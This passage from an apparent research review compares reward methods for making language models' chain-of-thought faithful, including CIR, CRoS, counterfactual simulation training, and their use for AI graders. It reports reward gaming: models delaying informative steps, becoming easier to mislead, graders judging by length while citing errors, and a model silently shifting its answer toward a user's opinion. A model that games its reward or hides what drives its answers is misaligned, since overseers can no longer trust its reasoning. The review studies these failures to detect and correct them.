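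CIR has a different weakness. It rises if the model leaves whatever settles the answer until the end of the text, because every informative step before then makes the answer more predictable and reduces the reward. Guessing doesn't raise CIR, because the original answer is then equally likely wherever the text is cut.

The team found signs of both problems:

| Reward | Average length in tokens | Informative steps | Reasoning that derives the answer |
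|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1,890 | 52% | Not given |
| Early Answering | 350 | 41% | 27% |
| CIR | 316 | 31% | 30% |
| CRoS | 1,762 | 54% | 74% |

The reward for inserted errors is given when a false conclusion is inserted into the model's reasoning, the model continues from there, and its final answer changes. A model that notices and corrects the error gets no reward, so it can gain reward by becoming easier to mislead. The share of responses with words that signal self-correction, such as "wait", fell to 12%, compared with 18% under the outcome reward. On a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out calculations fell from 80% to 31%. Part of the fall in self-correction may reflect shorter responses, which averaged 754 tokens. Accuracy on new puzzles didn't fall, but a grader trained this way could learn to accept false claims about the answers instead of rechecking them.

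Yu and colleagues argue that CRoS avoids these problems because it doesn't change the content of the steps. To test this, they inserted a sentence that revealed the answer at different points in the reasoning. The CRoS score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, and the error-insertion score ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. CRoS varied less in absolute terms but more relative to its size, and the two scores use different scales. The lengths and accuracies in the training experiments are better evidence for the method.

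Other results suggest that a truncation reward doesn't always do this much damage. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, adding a CIR or SR reward produced more task-specific steps and left accuracy on the trained tasks about the same. Yu and colleagues found only a small drop on trained tasks, from 34.5% with the outcome reward to 32.5% with CIR. The drop on new puzzles was larger, but it depended on the training data. When they trained on just one kind of puzzle, CIR scored 43.4% on new puzzles, above the outcome reward's 39.2% and close to CRoS's 45.0%.

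Adding SR to CIR raised the average length from 316 to 1,376 tokens and accuracy from 34.2% to 38.2%. Requiring a grader to match a reference might similarly keep it from writing empty rationales. But CRoS may suit graders badly, because their reasons often list separate defects that can come in any order. A grader could rely on every defect it lists and still score near zero on CRoS.

### Predicting how the model would answer a changed question

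Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning when it correctly implies how the model will behave. The model answers a question and a changed version of it. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question, the model's reasoning and answer to it, and the changed question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer to the changed question.

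In one case, a user described eating a doughnut her husband had saved for himself, asked whether this was wrong, and said she thought it wasn't. The model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with her, but it answered that the act was wrong when her opinion was removed from the prompt. Before training, its reasoning gave no sign of her influence. After training, it called the act inconsiderate and wrote that it would normally answer "yes" but was adjusting its answer to her view. The simulator could then predict the model's answer without her opinion.

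The simulation reward compares the explanation with the model's response to a changed input, so it uses information that isn't in the text. Two models can write the same explanation and earn different rewards if they respond differently to the change. The simulation reward can therefore detect mimicry that reference and support rewards miss.

In the experiments with cues, when the simulator predicted wrongly, the model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the cue. Hase and Potts then trained it on the rewrites and on the reasoning that had passed the test unchanged. On a set of logical questions, the simulator's detection of influential cues rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Overall, the score for cues improved by about 35 points. For more general changes, such as asking about a different substance, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the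 gain came from more predictable answers instead of better reasoning. Training on cues didn't carry over to these general changes. It also helped much less with cues against an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, than with cues in favour of one, where it rose from 34% to 72%.

Cheah and colleagues use a more direct reward, based on the inserted-word test of Siegel and colleagues. It favors explanations that mention an inserted word or user's opinion if the insertion changed the answer, and that leave it out if it didn't. When the insertions were random words, training raised the correlation between mention and influence from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The explanations also became shorter, particularly when they left out the insertion, so they may give a reader less context. The team determined each insertion's influence only before training, so some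 of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers.

### Combining these rewards with references

No published study appears to have applied simulation training or CRoS to graders, or combined either with a reference reward. Simulation training looks like the better choice to combine with a reference reward, because each reward rules out a failure that the other allows. A grader can earn a reference reward by giving the expected reason even if that reason had no influence on its verdict, and it can earn a simulation reward by honestly explaining a verdict it reached for a bad reason.

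In the worked example, the program could move the factual error to the other answer and check whether a simulator, given the original rationale, predicts the grader's new verdict. Suppose a correct prediction earns up to 1 point on top of the original reward.

| Grader | Verdict and reference reward | Simulation reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by accuracy, cites errors | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |
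| Decides by length, cites errors | 0.95 | Close to 0 | About 1 |
| Decides by length, cites length | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The advantage of deciding by accuracy grows from 0.05 to about 1. The grader would still have to judge by accuracy often enough for training to reinforce it, and the program would need reliable edits that move or repair the cited defect. A grader that judges accuracy before writing would also earn the full 2 points, so this combination would reward reason dependence without requiring text dependence.

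References could also be useful alongside DECERT. Human comments could supply the important issues that GPT-4o-mini tends to miss. DECERT's soundness check could catch false reasons that RationaleRM's matching model accepts because it isn't given the answers. The rationales would improve, but a grader that decides by length could still write them.

Simulation training may be harder to apply to graders than the worked example suggests, because its gains were small for cues that count against an answer, and graders such as RationaleRM's mostly give reasons against an answer. A first experiment could therefore test errors and strengths separately, by fixing a cited error in some pairs and removing a cited strength in others.
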